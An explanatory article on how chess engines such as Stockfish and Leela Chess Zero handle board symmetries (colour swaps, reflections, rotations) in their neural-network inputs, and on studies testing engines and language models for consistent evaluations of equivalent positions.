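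Each input has 256 weights. For each view, the program adds up the weights of the inputs that apply (at most 30) to get 256 totals. When a knight moves, the program only subtracts one set of weights and adds another, which makes the network fast. The program then puts the totals for the player to move first and the opponent's second, and three small layers turn these 512 numbers into an evaluation.

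Both views use the same weights, so the program has to present Black's position as if Black were White. It exchanges the colours and turns the board so that Black's pawns move up. Stockfish turns the board by 180 degrees, a method it inherited from shogi.

The code does this with a single XOR operation, which inverts selected binary digits of the square's number. XOR 63 produces the half-turn, XOR 56 the top-bottom reflection and XOR 7 the left-right reflection.

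| Piece | Square | After XOR 63 | After XOR 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White king, unmoved | e1 (4) | d8 (59) | e8 (60) |
| Black king, unmoved | e8 (60) | d1 (3) | e1 (4) |
| Black king, castled kingside | g8 (62) | b1 (1) | g1 (6) |
| Black king, castled queenside | c8 (58) | f1 (5) | c1 (2) |

The half-turn suits shogi, which has no castling. In chess, the half-turn moves White's king from its starting square to the square where Black's queen starts, while XOR 56 moves it to the square where Black's king starts.

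With XOR 63, Black's unmoved king used the same weights as a white king on d1, which has moved and can no longer castle. After Black castled kingside, Black's king used the weights for a white king on b1. The network could probably still learn to play both sides well, because the other pieces usually show how the board is oriented. But it had to learn many patterns twice, once for each colour.

### What the half-turn did to the colour-swap check

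This first network gave a position and its half-turn with colours exchanged exactly the same evaluation, because the program produced the same 512 numbers for both. The two positions are guaranteed to have the same true value only when neither side has castling rights. The colour swap is an exact symmetry for every chess position, but the network could still evaluate a position and its colour-swapped version differently.

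The size of that gap follows from how the transformations combine. Write c(s) for the colour swap of a position s, r(s) for its left-right reflection and h(s) for its half-turn with colours exchanged. Applying h after c exchanges the colours twice and leaves only the left-right reflection, so h(c(s)) = r(s). Since the network could not distinguish a position from its h version,

f(c(s)) = f(h(c(s))) = f(r(s)),

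where f is the evaluation for the player to move. A colour-swap check on this network therefore gave exactly the same gap as a left-right check.

In the forum thread *NNUE Question*, Ronald de Man, posting as syzygy (2020), wrote that the network in effect treats chess as left-right symmetric. He didn't know how closely the trained weights fitted that symmetry. Later in the thread, another programmer reported that flipping a position changed its score.

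Stockfish's developers knew about the mismatch early. The wiki cites a report that Terje Kirstihagen filed on 17 August 2020, eleven days after the network arrived. But replacing 63 with 56 in the program would have moved all of Black's pieces to squares that didn't match the existing weights. As syzygy explained, someone first had to train a new network with XOR 56 and show that it was stronger.

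Other engines had copied the half-turn along with the network format. In the thread *NNUE flip vs rotate in Minic/Igel/Rubichess/etc*, Madeleine Birchfield pointed out that Noda's own version of Stockfish had already switched to the reflection. Minic's developer had tried and failed to train a network with the new orientation.

Official Stockfish switched on 18 May 2021, in a change by Tomasz Sobczyk. The developers' notes, which appear in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210518-1606* (2021), report two matches against the previous version:

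| Time per player | Games | Gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move | 10,000 | 21.7 ± 3.4 |
| 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move | 20,000 | 5.9 ± 1.7 |

These matches don't show how much the corrected orientation affected playing strength, because the same change also doubled the number of totals per view to 512, added the enemy king to each view, and introduced eight small sub-networks for positions with different numbers of pieces. The wiki had called the half-turn's effect on playing strength unclear.

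### Keeping each king on files e to h

In the forum thread, syzygy also said that the choice between the half-turn and the reflection would not matter if the program always put the king on files a to d. The two differ only by a left-right reflection, and keeping the king on one side of the board removes that difference.

The remark prompted Sobczyk to try this with files e to h. If a player's king stood on files a to d, the program reflected that player's whole view left to right. Sobczyk reported in *NNUE Question* that this halved the network's size with no visible loss of strength, and that the network learned faster at first. Stockfish adopted the method on 15 August 2021.

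In Stockfish's source code, the square of a piece in either player's view is

s XOR (56 if the view is Black's) XOR (7 if the player's own king is on files a to d).

A comment above this line still describes the first step as a 180-degree rotation. A program that followed the comment instead of the code would also get the right squares if it checked the king's file after rotating, for the reason syzygy gave.

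The next table follows three pieces through this calculation, first in a position and then in its left-right reflection.

| | White king | Black king | White pawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | c1 | g8 | a4 |
| White's view | f1 | b8 | h4 |
| Black's view | c8 | g1 | a5 |
| Reflected position | f1 | b8 | h4 |
| White's view | f1 | b8 | h4 |
| Black's view | c8 | g1 | a5 |

Both positions produce the same two views, so the network returns the same evaluation for each. White's king triggers a reflection in the original, and Black's king triggers one in the copy.

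This design needs weights for only 32 squares of a player's own king instead of 64. Each king square is paired with 11 piece types on 64 squares (the two sides' pieces count separately, but their kings share a type), so the number of inputs per view fell from 11 × 64 × 64 = 45,056 to 22,528. The developers also doubled the number of totals per view, from 512 to 1,024, so the first layer still had about 23 million weights.

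According to the notes in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005* (2021), the new version won 2,434 games, lost 2,251 and drew 17,795 at the shorter time limit. At the longer one, it won 442, lost 333 and drew 9,001. The developers had also changed the training data and the size of a later layer, so these results don't isolate the effect of the reflection either.

### When the two views face different ways

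The program reflects each player's view of the board separately, so one may be mirrored when the other isn't. Sobczyk had thought this might be disastrous and was surprised that it wasn't.

Reflecting the view lost information in Sobczyk's first experiment, where each view contained only the player's own king. Suppose all the pieces except the kings are arranged with left-right symmetry, and White's king is on g1. If Black's king is on g8, the program leaves Black's view unchanged. If it is on b8, the program reflects the view, which moves the king to the g-file and leaves the other pieces looking the same. The network therefore receives the same input whether the kings are on the same side of the board or on opposite sides. Players treat these positions very differently, because with the kings on opposite sides they can advance pawns against the enemy king without exposing their own.

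The version that Stockfish adopted doesn't have this problem, because each view now contains both kings. One view is enough to reconstruct the position up to a left-right reflection. In the forum thread, the chess programmer H. G. Muller had criticised the original network for never combining the two kings in one input.

Stockfish and the Chinese chess engine Pikafish use the king's file to decide whether to reflect a position. This rule always gives an answer in chess, because a chessboard has no middle file. A Chinese chess board has nine files, and each king starts on the middle one. Reflecting the board leaves that king where it is, so the rule doesn't determine which version to use. According to a reply in *NNUE Weight Symmetry* (Klamath233), a discussion about Pikafish, the engine reflects a king on file f to file d, but its network can still be asymmetric when the king is on the middle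 file. Left-right checks on Pikafish are therefore informative for those positions.

### Castling rights are missing from the input

Stockfish's network doesn't receive castling or en passant rights as input, so it gives the same evaluation to two states that differ only in those rights. A comment in Stockfish's code defines the inputs of the 2021 design as the position of the player's own king combined with the positions of the pieces.

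In the earlier rook endgame, White wins with the castling right, but the same position without it is a draw, and so is the left-right reflection. The network must give all three states the same value, so that value is off by at least 0.5 for either the win or the draws.

Daniel Shawul gives an example from Chess960 in *NNUE Question*. In one of two mirror-image positions, a player can give checkmate by castling kingside. In the other, castling kingside moves the king and rook to the far side of the board and doesn't give mate. A network that leaves out castling rights and mirrors the king's view can't distinguish the two positions.

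Stockfish's search can correct such mistakes because it works from the full state and considers castling and en passant captures whenever they are legal. The network's missing information about castling rights is more likely to matter when castling is many moves away, or when the evaluation depends mainly on whether a king will ever reach safety. The network can still partly infer these rights from the arrangement of the pieces, since a king on e1 with rooks on a1 and h1 can usually still castle.

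In 2020, syzygy expected a future network to take castling rights into account. He suggested that developers could then still use the reflection by also training the network on mirror images of positions without castling rights. Stockfish instead left castling rights out of the input and reflected every position.

### What changed in 2026

Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, added a second group of inputs, called threat inputs, that record which pieces attack which others. According to the release notes, they make evaluations more accurate. A reflection changes where the attacks are on the board but not which pieces are attacking which, so the engine can orient threat inputs the same way as the piece positions.

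A change from June 2026 shows that the program also reflects its threat inputs when the king crosses the centre line. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260610-0640* (2026), the program has to recalculate all the threat inputs for a view at that crossing. A king move normally changes only a few attacks, so a full recalculation makes sense only if the inputs are reflected.

The same change merged the threat inputs and the piece positions into one set of totals for each player. Neither group includes castling rights, so these totals are the same whether or not a player can castle.

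Stockfish's developers removed some threat inputs in 2026. In February, they dropped the inputs for attacks on kings, which saved 13 megabytes (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*, 2026). Stockfish 19 removed other redundant inputs and gained up to 44 rating points over Stockfish 18. These removals make the network smaller but don't give it information about castling.

### A gain for Leorik

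Thomas Jahn, the sole developer of the chess engine Leorik, measured the effect of left-right reflection more directly. Leorik's network receives 768 inputs per view, one for each combination of 64 squares, six piece types and two colours. In late 2025, Jahn reported in *Devlog of Leorik* that reflecting each view whenever the player's own king was on files e to h gained about 20 rating points.

Without the reflection, Leorik's network treated a position and its mirror image as unrelated and had to learn the same patterns twice. Adding the reflection made the engine about 10% slower, because it has to recompute a whole view when the king crosses the middle of the board, but the better evaluations more than made up for the lost speed. Stronger engines reduce the slowdown by storing earlier totals and updating those instead.

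A 20-point lead means an expected score of about 53% against the old version. Jahn doesn't give the number of games or a margin of error for this figure, so the exact gain is uncertain. A second change gained about 10 points by using different final weights depending on how many pieces remain. Together, the network improvements made Leorik about 30 points stronger.

Leorik gained strength from the reflection even though it isn't exact while a player can castle. This is possible because a match measures the average effect over many positions. The network learns faster from positions where the reflection is exact or nearly so, and search can correct some of the errors in the others. The gain doesn't show that the reflection is safe in any particular position.

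A reader of Jahn's log raised a problem that would arise if Leorik's network received castling rights. White's king might cross to the other half of the board while Black's is still on e8 and able to castle. From White's side, the reflected board would show Black's king on d8 with a castling right, which is impossible in standard chess. Jahn, who had not tested whether adding castling inputs would help, replied that networks of this type usually have none.

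### Leela's two input formats

Leela Chess Zero's network receives castling rights as part of its input. In *Optimized Kernels in MobileNet Architectures for Computer Chess*, Mathiot, Goudet and Cazenave describe its classic input as 112 eight-by-eight grids of numbers. Six grids show the pieces of the player to move, six show the opponent's, and one marks a repeated position. The program supplies these 13 grids for the current position and the seven before it, 104 in total. The other eight grids hold castling rights and further information about the rules.

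Leela's input always puts the player to move first, so most of it stays the same after a colour swap. But according to the Chessprogramming wiki, Leela's board also records whether it has been colour-flipped. If the network receives that flag, it can still evaluate a position and its colour swap differently, as AlphaZero's network could. The classic input format also encodes a position and its left-right reflection as different inputs.

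In April 2020, Leela's developers added an optional format that goes further. The release notes in *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?* describe it as an attempt to make training data canonical, so that trivially equivalent positions produce the same input. If such a format is to merge only positions that are guaranteed to be equal under the rules, it must leave the board unchanged while either player has castling rights. After that, the only change it can make while pawns remain is to reflect the board left to right.

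Two games can reach mirror-image positions through move sequences that don't mirror each other. Their inputs will still differ because they include the move history, so the format can't guarantee equal evaluations for every pair of mirror-image positions.

Leela's optional format does not merge a position with its reflection while either side still has the right to castle, so the network can learn what that right is worth. Stockfish merges every position with its reflection and relies on search to find the cases where castling makes a difference.

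### Testing an engine with a built-in symmetry

A network of Stockfish's 2021 design would pass every colour-swap and left-right check of its static evaluation even with random weights. Passing them after training is therefore no evidence that the network understands chess. These checks can only find programming errors, such as a wrongly numbered square. The design guarantees symmetry only in the network's evaluation, so search can still treat a position and its symmetric counterpart differently.

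| Network | Equal by construction | When the values can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, August 2020 to May 2021 | Half-turn with colours exchanged | With castling rights |
| Stockfish, May to August 2021 | Colour swap | Never |
| Stockfish since August 2021 | Colour swap and left-right reflection | For the reflection, with castling rights |

A tester can learn about the current network only by using an exact symmetry that isn't built in. Positions with pawns have no such symmetry among the rotations, reflections and colour swaps. A position without pawns or castling rights has up to sixteen equivalent versions, but because the colour swap and left-right reflection are built in, these fall into groups of four with the same input. The network can therefore give at most four different evaluations, and the tester needs only the original position, its top-bottom reflection and its two quarter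 turns, all with the colours unchanged.

A built-in symmetry can also make a wrong evaluation look consistent. If a tester ignores the castling right in the rook endgame and compares the position with its left-right reflection, Stockfish's network gives both positions the same evaluation, although their true values differ.

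## What rotation and colour-swap tests found in chess engines

Long before engines used neural networks, chess programmers used symmetry checks to find bugs in their code. A handwritten evaluation should give equivalent positions exactly the same score, so a difference usually means one of its rules is wrong. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues ran similar checks on complete engines, including their search. Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish scored most equivalent positions alike, but in the worst case shown, Leela's estimate of a player's winning chances changed by 69 percentage points.

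### How programmers check a handwritten evaluation

Robert Hyatt's engine Crafty has a built-in command that tests whether its evaluation is symmetric. In Debian's copy of the source file *evtest.c*, the program reads a position, removes all castling rights and calculates the static evaluation. It then reflects the position left to right, swaps the colours and reflects it again, re-evaluating it after each step. If the four scores match, it prints nothing. Otherwise it prints all four scores and the board. DragonFly BSD hosts a later copy of the file, from 2014, that runs the same test.

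Crafty deletes the castling rights before the first evaluation, so all four positions are equivalent under the rules of chess. It also clears its stored pawn-structure score before each evaluation, because reusing an old score could hide a mistake.

In the 2013 forum thread *Position flipping*, Hyatt wrote that such mistakes used to be very common in Crafty, when it had separate code for White and Black. After he merged the two, the usual mistake was to check the file to the left of a pawn but not the one to the right. Suppose a rule penalises isolated pawns, which have no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file, but the code checks only the file to the left. White has pawns on c3, c4 and d4, none of them isolated. The code finds no pawn on the b-file and wrongly penalises both c-pawns. In the reflected position, the pawns stand on f3, f4 and e4, and the code wrongly penalises only the e-pawn,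 so the two scores differ by one penalty.

Crafty's colour swap failed to move the en passant square. Hyatt called this an oversight, but it did no harm because he never searched the swapped positions.

Other programmers in the thread also found mistakes this way. One, asanjuan, flipped 17,000 positions and found three more bugs in an evaluation, all embarrassingly simple. Another, michiguel, ran the check at every evaluation in debugging mode, adding the left-right reflection only when neither side could castle. But a Stockfish developer had not used that engine's flip function in years and planned to remove it.

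The check works well on handwritten evaluations because they are sums of separate rules. A programmer who finds a discrepancy can print each rule's contribution and see which ones differ. A neural network has no separate rules to compare, since its evaluation depends on millions of learned weights.

The colour swap can also test code that doesn't evaluate positions. The programmer sje suggested counting all legal move sequences of a given length from a position and from its colour swap. If the counts differ, the program has applied the rules incorrectly from at least one of the two positions.

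### Asymmetries that programmers wanted

Not every gap comes from a slip. In outAtime's forum thread *testing eval*, the programmer JVMerlino reports finding several symmetry bugs but deliberately keeping one asymmetry, a different score for kings that have castled kingside and queenside. Sje cites an older example, the program Chess 4.x, which multiplied its bonus for advanced pawns by a number that depended on the file:

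| File | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0 | 0 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |

A left-right reflection moves a pawn from the e-file to the d-file, which reduces its multiplier from 7.0 to 5.4. Sje thought this was a legitimate choice. Hyatt thought it was a bad idea, because mirroring the board wouldn't change a player's judgement of a game. Hyatt is right about positions without castling rights, where a position and its mirror image have the same value. The f-file's multiplier may be low because kings usually castle kingside, where advancing that pawn exposes them. But a program can check where the king is instead of inferring it from the pawn's file.

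The same conflict comes up with tables that give a piece a bonus that depends on its square. In *Arasan test suite with minimal depth* (2018), Dann Corbit calls any difference among the four versions of a position an evaluation bug, but adds that none of the tables he derived from data was symmetric. An asymmetric table may fit the average game better and still misjudge one of two mirror-image positions.

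Crafty's four versions of a position also miss some errors. In a pawnless position without castling rights, diagonal reflections are also exact symmetries, and sje suggested testing them. Hyatt had trouble imagining a bug that would pass the first four comparisons and fail this one. Michiguel answered with a table that is symmetric from left to right and from top to bottom but not along the diagonals. For example, a bishop might lose points on the first or last rank but not on the a-file or h-file.

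### A gap that exposed a wrong calculation

Tord Romstad, in *SEE problem*, describes a harder case. Romstad, who wrote the program that Stockfish grew out of, noticed that his evaluation gave different scores to this position and its colour swap:

4r2k/pp4p1/2p1P3/2Q5/3p4/P2Br3/1PP4q/1K2R3 b - -

White has a pawn on e6, a queen on c5 and a rook on e1. Black has rooks on e3 and e8. The evaluation gives White's pawn a bonus if the pawn can safely advance to e7, and checks this by calculating the captures that could follow on that square.

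Both black rooks can capture on e7. The program first tried capturing with the rook on e3, which was blocking White's rook. That capture lets White's rook recapture, so the program rated the advance as safe. But if Black captures with the rook on e8 instead, White's rook stays blocked and the queen has to recapture. After two more captures, White has given up a queen and a pawn for two rooks, which the program counted as losing a pawn.

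After the colour swap, Black's pawn is on e3 and White's rooks are on e1 and e6. The program now started with the rook on e1, the counterpart of the one on e8, and correctly calculated that the advance loses a pawn. It probably scanned the squares from the first rank upwards both times, so reversing the ranks changed which rook came first.

Romstad could tell from the gap that one score was wrong, but he had to follow the captures himself to find out which. One reply recommended swapping the colours when Black is to move, so that the program evaluates only positions with White to move. That would make the two scores equal, but the program could still start with the wrong rook in other positions, and swapping the colours would no longer expose the mistake.

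### Testing two complete engines

Fluri and colleagues tested the evaluations that engines return after a search. They ran version 0.29 of Leela Chess Zero with 400 search nodes, or visits to positions, per evaluation. They turned off parallel computation so that the same position gave the same result each time, apart from negligible rounding differences on the graphics card.

The colour-swap test used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Each position came from after move 15 and had at least ten pieces, including more than five that were neither pawns nor kings, or more than six if there was no queen.

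Positions with many pieces but no pawns or castling rights are rare in master games, so Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 random ones to test rotations and reflections. Each had eight pieces, with the same four types on both sides. Endgame tablebases cover at most seven pieces, so the researchers could not look up the right answers. They applied seven transformations to every position and recorded the largest gap in the engine's evaluations.

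Fluri and colleagues then repeated the tests on Stockfish 15.1, which could use either a neural network or the older handwritten evaluation. To match Leela's strength at 400 nodes, Stockfish needed about 81,000 nodes with the network and 4.1 million with the handwritten evaluation. They found these node counts by playing matches of at least 1,000 games. They converted Stockfish's centipawn scores to probabilities of winning, drawing and losing, and then converted those to Leela's scale from -1 to 1.

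These are short searches. At the speeds Silver and colleagues reported in 2017, AlphaZero would have examined 400 positions in about 5 milliseconds, and Stockfish 81,000 in just over 1 millisecond. Fluri and colleagues chose 400 nodes as a compromise between speed and strength, and cite tests suggesting that Leela is already superhuman at that setting. Their results are therefore better evidence about strong engines' evaluations after a very brief search than after a long one.

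### How often the evaluations differed

The table shows the share of positions with a gap above each threshold. "Rotation" is the largest gap across the seven rotations and reflections.

| Engine and nodes | Test | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, 400 | Rotation | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Leela, 400 | Colour swap | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |
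| Stockfish, network, 81,000 | Rotation | 7.5% | 5.6% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 0.8% | <0.01% |
| Stockfish, network, 81,000 | Colour swap | 25.0% | 15.3% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Stockfish, handwritten, 4.1 million | Rotation | 3.7% | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Stockfish, handwritten, 4.1 million | Colour swap | 16.4% | 7.9% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.03% | <0.01% |

Most of Leela's gaps are small. A gap of 0.05 means only that at least one of the two evaluations is off by 0.025 or more, which would rarely matter to a player. But in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%), the gap exceeded 0.5, so at least one evaluation was off by more than 0.25.

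Fluri and colleagues show a few of the worst cases as diagrams. In two of them, rotating the board or swapping the colours changed Leela's estimate of the probability that the player to move would win. The larger change was 69 percentage points, so at least one of the estimates before and after it was wrong by 34 points or more. On the scale from -1 to 1, the gap would be 0.69 if all of that probability moved from a win to a draw, and 1.38 if it all moved to a loss.

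The engines' percentages can't be compared directly, even though both use the same scale. Leela returns 1 or -1 only when it has found a forced checkmate. The conversion from Stockfish's score to winning chances gives 100% whenever the score is high enough, even without a forced checkmate. So when an engine finds a winning line in one orientation but not in another, the gap tends to be larger for Stockfish. Fluri and colleagues also take Stockfish's many large gaps as a sign that its conversion is poorly calibrated.

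### Why the two engines show opposite patterns

Leela had small gaps far more often under rotation than under the colour swap, while Stockfish had them more often under the colour swap. Part of Leela's difference comes from the way the test counts. A position has seven chances to exceed the threshold under rotation and only one under the colour swap. If 20.2% of positions exceed 0.05 at least once, the average for a single transformation must be at least

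20.2% / 7 ≈ 2.9%.

This is still about seven times Leela's 0.4% for the colour swap, so the counting can't explain the whole difference. Stockfish's figure for any single transformation can't exceed 7.5%, so using it would only widen the gap with the 25.0% for the colour swap.

Fluri and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but Leela's input format and training data may account for it. Leela's network receives almost the same input for a position and its colour swap, but a different one for a rotated board. Its training data also probably included few positions with eight pieces and no pawns, which would make its evaluations of them less reliable.

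Stockfish 15.1's network has the colour swap built in, so the static evaluations can't account for its 25.0%. The likely source is search, where the engine may examine equivalent moves in a different order. A further experiment supports this inference. Fluri and colleagues reran Stockfish's handwritten evaluation with only 81,000 nodes, the number they had used for the network:

| Stockfish with 81,000 nodes | Test | > 0.05 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
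|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Colour swap | 25.0% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Handwritten | Colour swap | 25.8% | 4.5% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Network | Rotation | 7.5% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Handwritten | Rotation | 25.9% | 12.4% | 6.9% | 3.6% |

Two very different evaluations produced almost the same gaps under the colour swap when they used the same search and number of nodes. The network did much better than the handwritten rules under rotation, so the quality of the evaluation matters for that test.

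The network's low rotation figure of 7.5% includes some large errors. Nearly half of those gaps exceeded 0.25, compared with about a fifth for the colour swap, and gaps above 0.5 were twice as common under rotation. The positions may be the reason. Random placement often leaves a piece undefended or a king exposed, so many of these positions are probably either a quick win or a plain draw. When Stockfish recognises this in every orientation, small centipawn differences barely affect the winning chances calculated from them. When it misses a winning line in one orientation, the gap is large. Master middlegames more often have intermediate evaluations, where a few centipawns visibly change the winning chances. Testing this explanation would require running both checks on the same pawnless positions, which also allow the colour swap.

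### Searching for the worst positions

Random sampling finds rare failures slowly. At 1,600 nodes, Leela had a gap above 0.75 on only about 5 of 50,000 random positions, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions with the largest gaps and makes new ones from them.

The algorithm starts with 1,000 random pawnless positions and scores each by how much the engine's evaluation changes when the board is rotated 180 degrees. It pairs high-scoring positions and exchanges pieces between the two boards. It then makes a random change to each result, such as moving a piece, playing a legal move, rotating the board, changing the player to move or replacing one type of piece on both sides. After up to 20 generations it starts again with a new population, and it stops after analysing 50,000 positions.

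| Method, Leela with 1,600 nodes | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Genetic algorithm, run 1 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0% |
| Genetic algorithm, run 2 | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | <0.01% |
| Genetic algorithm, run 3 | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0% |

Fluri and colleagues report an improvement of up to nine times, which matches the first run's 0.09% against 0.01%. The second run found about twenty times as many gaps above 0.75 as random sampling did, based on the rounded figures in the table. It also found one gap above 1.0, while random sampling at this number of nodes found none.

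However, the genetic algorithm found fewer gaps above 0.05. This is easy to explain if the random figures count the largest of seven gaps, as in the main experiment, because the algorithm searched only for failures under the half-turn.

The failures the search found may also be less varied than random ones. A full run of 20 generations uses 20,000 positions, so a limit of 50,000 allows only two or three populations unless some stop early. Many positions in each population descend from the same few ancestors, so a hundred failures could be variations on a few mistakes. This hardly matters to a programmer looking for an example to study, but the percentages don't measure how often the engine fails in general.

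### How much more search helps

Fluri and colleagues measured the effect of search most thoroughly with a check that doesn't involve symmetry. An engine's evaluation should stay about the same after it plays the move it recommends, allowing for the change of player. They ran this check on Leela at seven search lengths, using positions from master games:

| Search nodes | Gap > 0.05 | Gap > 0.25 | Gap > 0.5 |
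|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 0.06% | <0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | <0.01% |

Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, reduced the failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. One failure at the standard setting was a blunder in a position from a master game. Leela recommended moving a rook to e8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, Leela lowered that estimate to 0% because White could force checkmate.

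These percentages don't carry over to rotations and colour swaps, but two other comparisons cover those directly. With Stockfish's handwritten evaluation, searching about fifty times as many nodes (4.1 million instead of 81,000) reduced the share of gaps above 0.25 from 4.5% to 1.4% for colour swaps and from 12.4% to 1.2% for rotations. For Leela, if both experiments counted gaps in the same way, searching four times as many nodes reduced the share of random positions with a rotation gap above 0.05 from 20.2% to 15.0%, and above 0.5 from 0.09% to 0.05%. The last figure is based on only about 25 positions.

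Fluri and colleagues cautiously conclude from the Stockfish results that the amount of search affects consistency more than the quality of the evaluation does. The colour-swap results fit this conclusion, but the rotation results are less clear, because at 81,000 nodes the network had fewer than a third as many gaps above 0.25 as the handwritten evaluation.

### Tests since 2023

Nobody appears to have repeated the Leela experiments on a version from 2025 or 2026, so the percentages above describe engines that are several years old. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the earlier Stockfish tests by Méndez and colleagues and found much better agreement when searches were deeper and positions were realistic.

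In late 2025, Hu and colleagues tested six general-purpose language models, rather than engines, using a half-turn, a left-right reflection and a colour swap. They kept only pairs of positions that Stockfish 16.1 scored nearly the same, so their results can't show how consistent Stockfish is.

The language models were far less consistent than the engines. Hu and colleagues counted a pair as consistent if the two scores were within 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. Grok 4.1 Fast did best under the half-turn, with 10.6% of 500 pairs consistent, and DeepSeek Chat did worst, with 1.6%. The models did better under the left-right reflection, where DeepSeek Chat was consistent on 76.0% of pairs. Their scores were also inaccurate, differing from Stockfish's by at least 330 centipawns on average.

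Many of the failures under rotation began with misreading the board. The six models' answers included 1,367 refusals to score a rotated position, and 1,324 of these described the position as illegal or impossible, although every position was legal. In 818 answers, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king. In 444 of the 500 positions, the half-turn had put White's king on one of the last two ranks, where it rarely stands in ordinary games. Hu and colleagues also found that averages can hide such failures. GPT-5.1 had the largest average gap under rotation, 2,531 centipawns, partly because it gave ordinary scores to both positions in 366 pairs. DeepSeek Chat's average of 997 came from only 32 pairs, because most of its other answers were checkmate scores or refusals, which the average left out.

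## Why Stockfish scores equivalent positions differently

Stockfish's neural network gives a position, its colour swap and its left-right reflection the same static evaluation, but the complete engine often scores them differently. The difference arises during search, where reflecting the board changes the order in which Stockfish considers moves. This order affects which moves it examines deeply and which it dismisses after a brief look. Méndez and colleagues found many such differences and treated them as signs of faults in the engine. Martin and colleagues repeated the tests, traced the cause and concluded that the engine was not faulty.

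### Tests at depth 10

Méndez and colleagues tested Stockfish 15, the newest version at the time, on more than 40,000 positions. The engine searched each one to depth 10, or five moves by each side. The positions included random arrangements of pieces, endgames, checkmate problems and about 600 positions from real games.

They used three symmetries: the colour swap, a reflection in the board's central axis, and, for positions without pawns, a reflection in the a1–h8 diagonal. The axis reflection is almost certainly the left-right one, since they allowed it with pawns on the board. They also ran two other checks. In one, they replaced a piece with a stronger one, which should not lower its owner's score. In the other, they played the engine's recommended move, which should leave the score about the same.

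Small differences didn't count as failures. If x and y are the two scores in centipawns, with the sign of one reversed after a colour swap, the pair passed if either

|x − y| / (|x| + |y|) ≤ δ or |x − y| ≤ ε.

Méndez and colleagues tried many values of the thresholds δ and ε, and often used δ = 0.25 and ε = 25. With these values, scores of 1,000 and 1,100 pass because the ratio is only 0.05. Both scores mean the player is winning easily. Scores of 50 and 150 are just as far apart but fail, with a ratio of 0.5. The ratio is always 1 when the scores have opposite signs, so 5 and -5 pass only because they differ by less than 25.

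Martin and colleagues describe all three symmetries and give the condition about pawns, but they give none about castling, so it is unclear how the study handled castling rights. They say two symmetric positions are equivalent if every move on one board is also possible on the other. Taken literally, this excludes left-right pairs in which a player can castle immediately, but not those in which the player still has the right to castle but a bishop is in the way. Some left-right pairs from real games may therefore have had different values. The colour-swap results don't have this problem, as long as the program swapped the castling rights too.

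Stockfish failed some checks of every kind, so Méndez and colleagues concluded that their method could identify problems in the best available engine. They suspected that the order of moves during search was the main cause of the failures, but had no direct evidence.

### Deeper searches and real games

Martin and colleagues first ran the original code on the same positions, with the same Stockfish version and search depth, and got nearly the same results. Of the colour-swap pairs, 30.9% failed with the strict thresholds (δ = 0.05 and ε = 10) and 10.5% failed with the loose ones (δ = 0.5 and ε = 100). A second run gave identical figures, because Stockfish makes no random choices when it runs on a single thread.

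The researchers doubted that depth 10 was a fair test, and the four titled players they interviewed all said it was too shallow for any use. Some wanted a depth of at least 25 or 30. The players also said how much a score difference matters depends on the position. One considered an advantage of 0.3 pawns significant in a quiet opening, while another could accept a loss of 5 pawns in a chaotic position if a human opponent would struggle to find the right moves.

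Martin and colleagues then varied the depth, the positions and the version of Stockfish. The table shows the average change in the share of failed checks, in percentage points, across all the thresholds they tried.

| Change | Colour swap | Axis reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Original positions, depth 15 or 20 instead of 10 | +6.9 | -1.9 |
| Real-game positions only, depth 20 instead of 10 | -7.7 | -6.9 |
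| Original positions, depth 10, Stockfish 16 instead of 15 | -3.7 | -0.9 |

On the original positions, deeper search made axis-reflection failures slightly less common but colour-swap failures more common, although it had been expected to reduce both. On positions from real games, it did reduce both. Even at depth 10, the real-game positions had fewer large gaps between scores than the full set. With the loosest thresholds, about 1% of them failed, compared with 10% of the full set.

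A larger test used 21,000 positions from Lichess games by players ranging from amateurs to top grandmasters. On average, 3.4% of axis reflections failed at depth 20, and almost none failed when the allowed difference in score exceeded 30 centipawns.

### A gap that comes and goes

In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish 15 gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns at depth 20. After a colour swap, it gave Black an advantage of 2.17 pawns, though the size of the advantage should have stayed the same. The scores differ by 1.51 pawns (151 centipawns), so at least one is wrong by about 0.75 pawns or more. The pair fails even the loose thresholds, since the difference divided by the sum of the two scores is 151/283, or 0.53.

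With δ = 0.25 and ε = 25, the same pair gave these results at depths 2 to 30:

| Depth | Check |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 9 | Passed |
| 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 11 | Failed |
| 12 to 19 | Passed |
| 20, 22, 24 | Failed |
| 21, 23, 25 to 30 | Passed |

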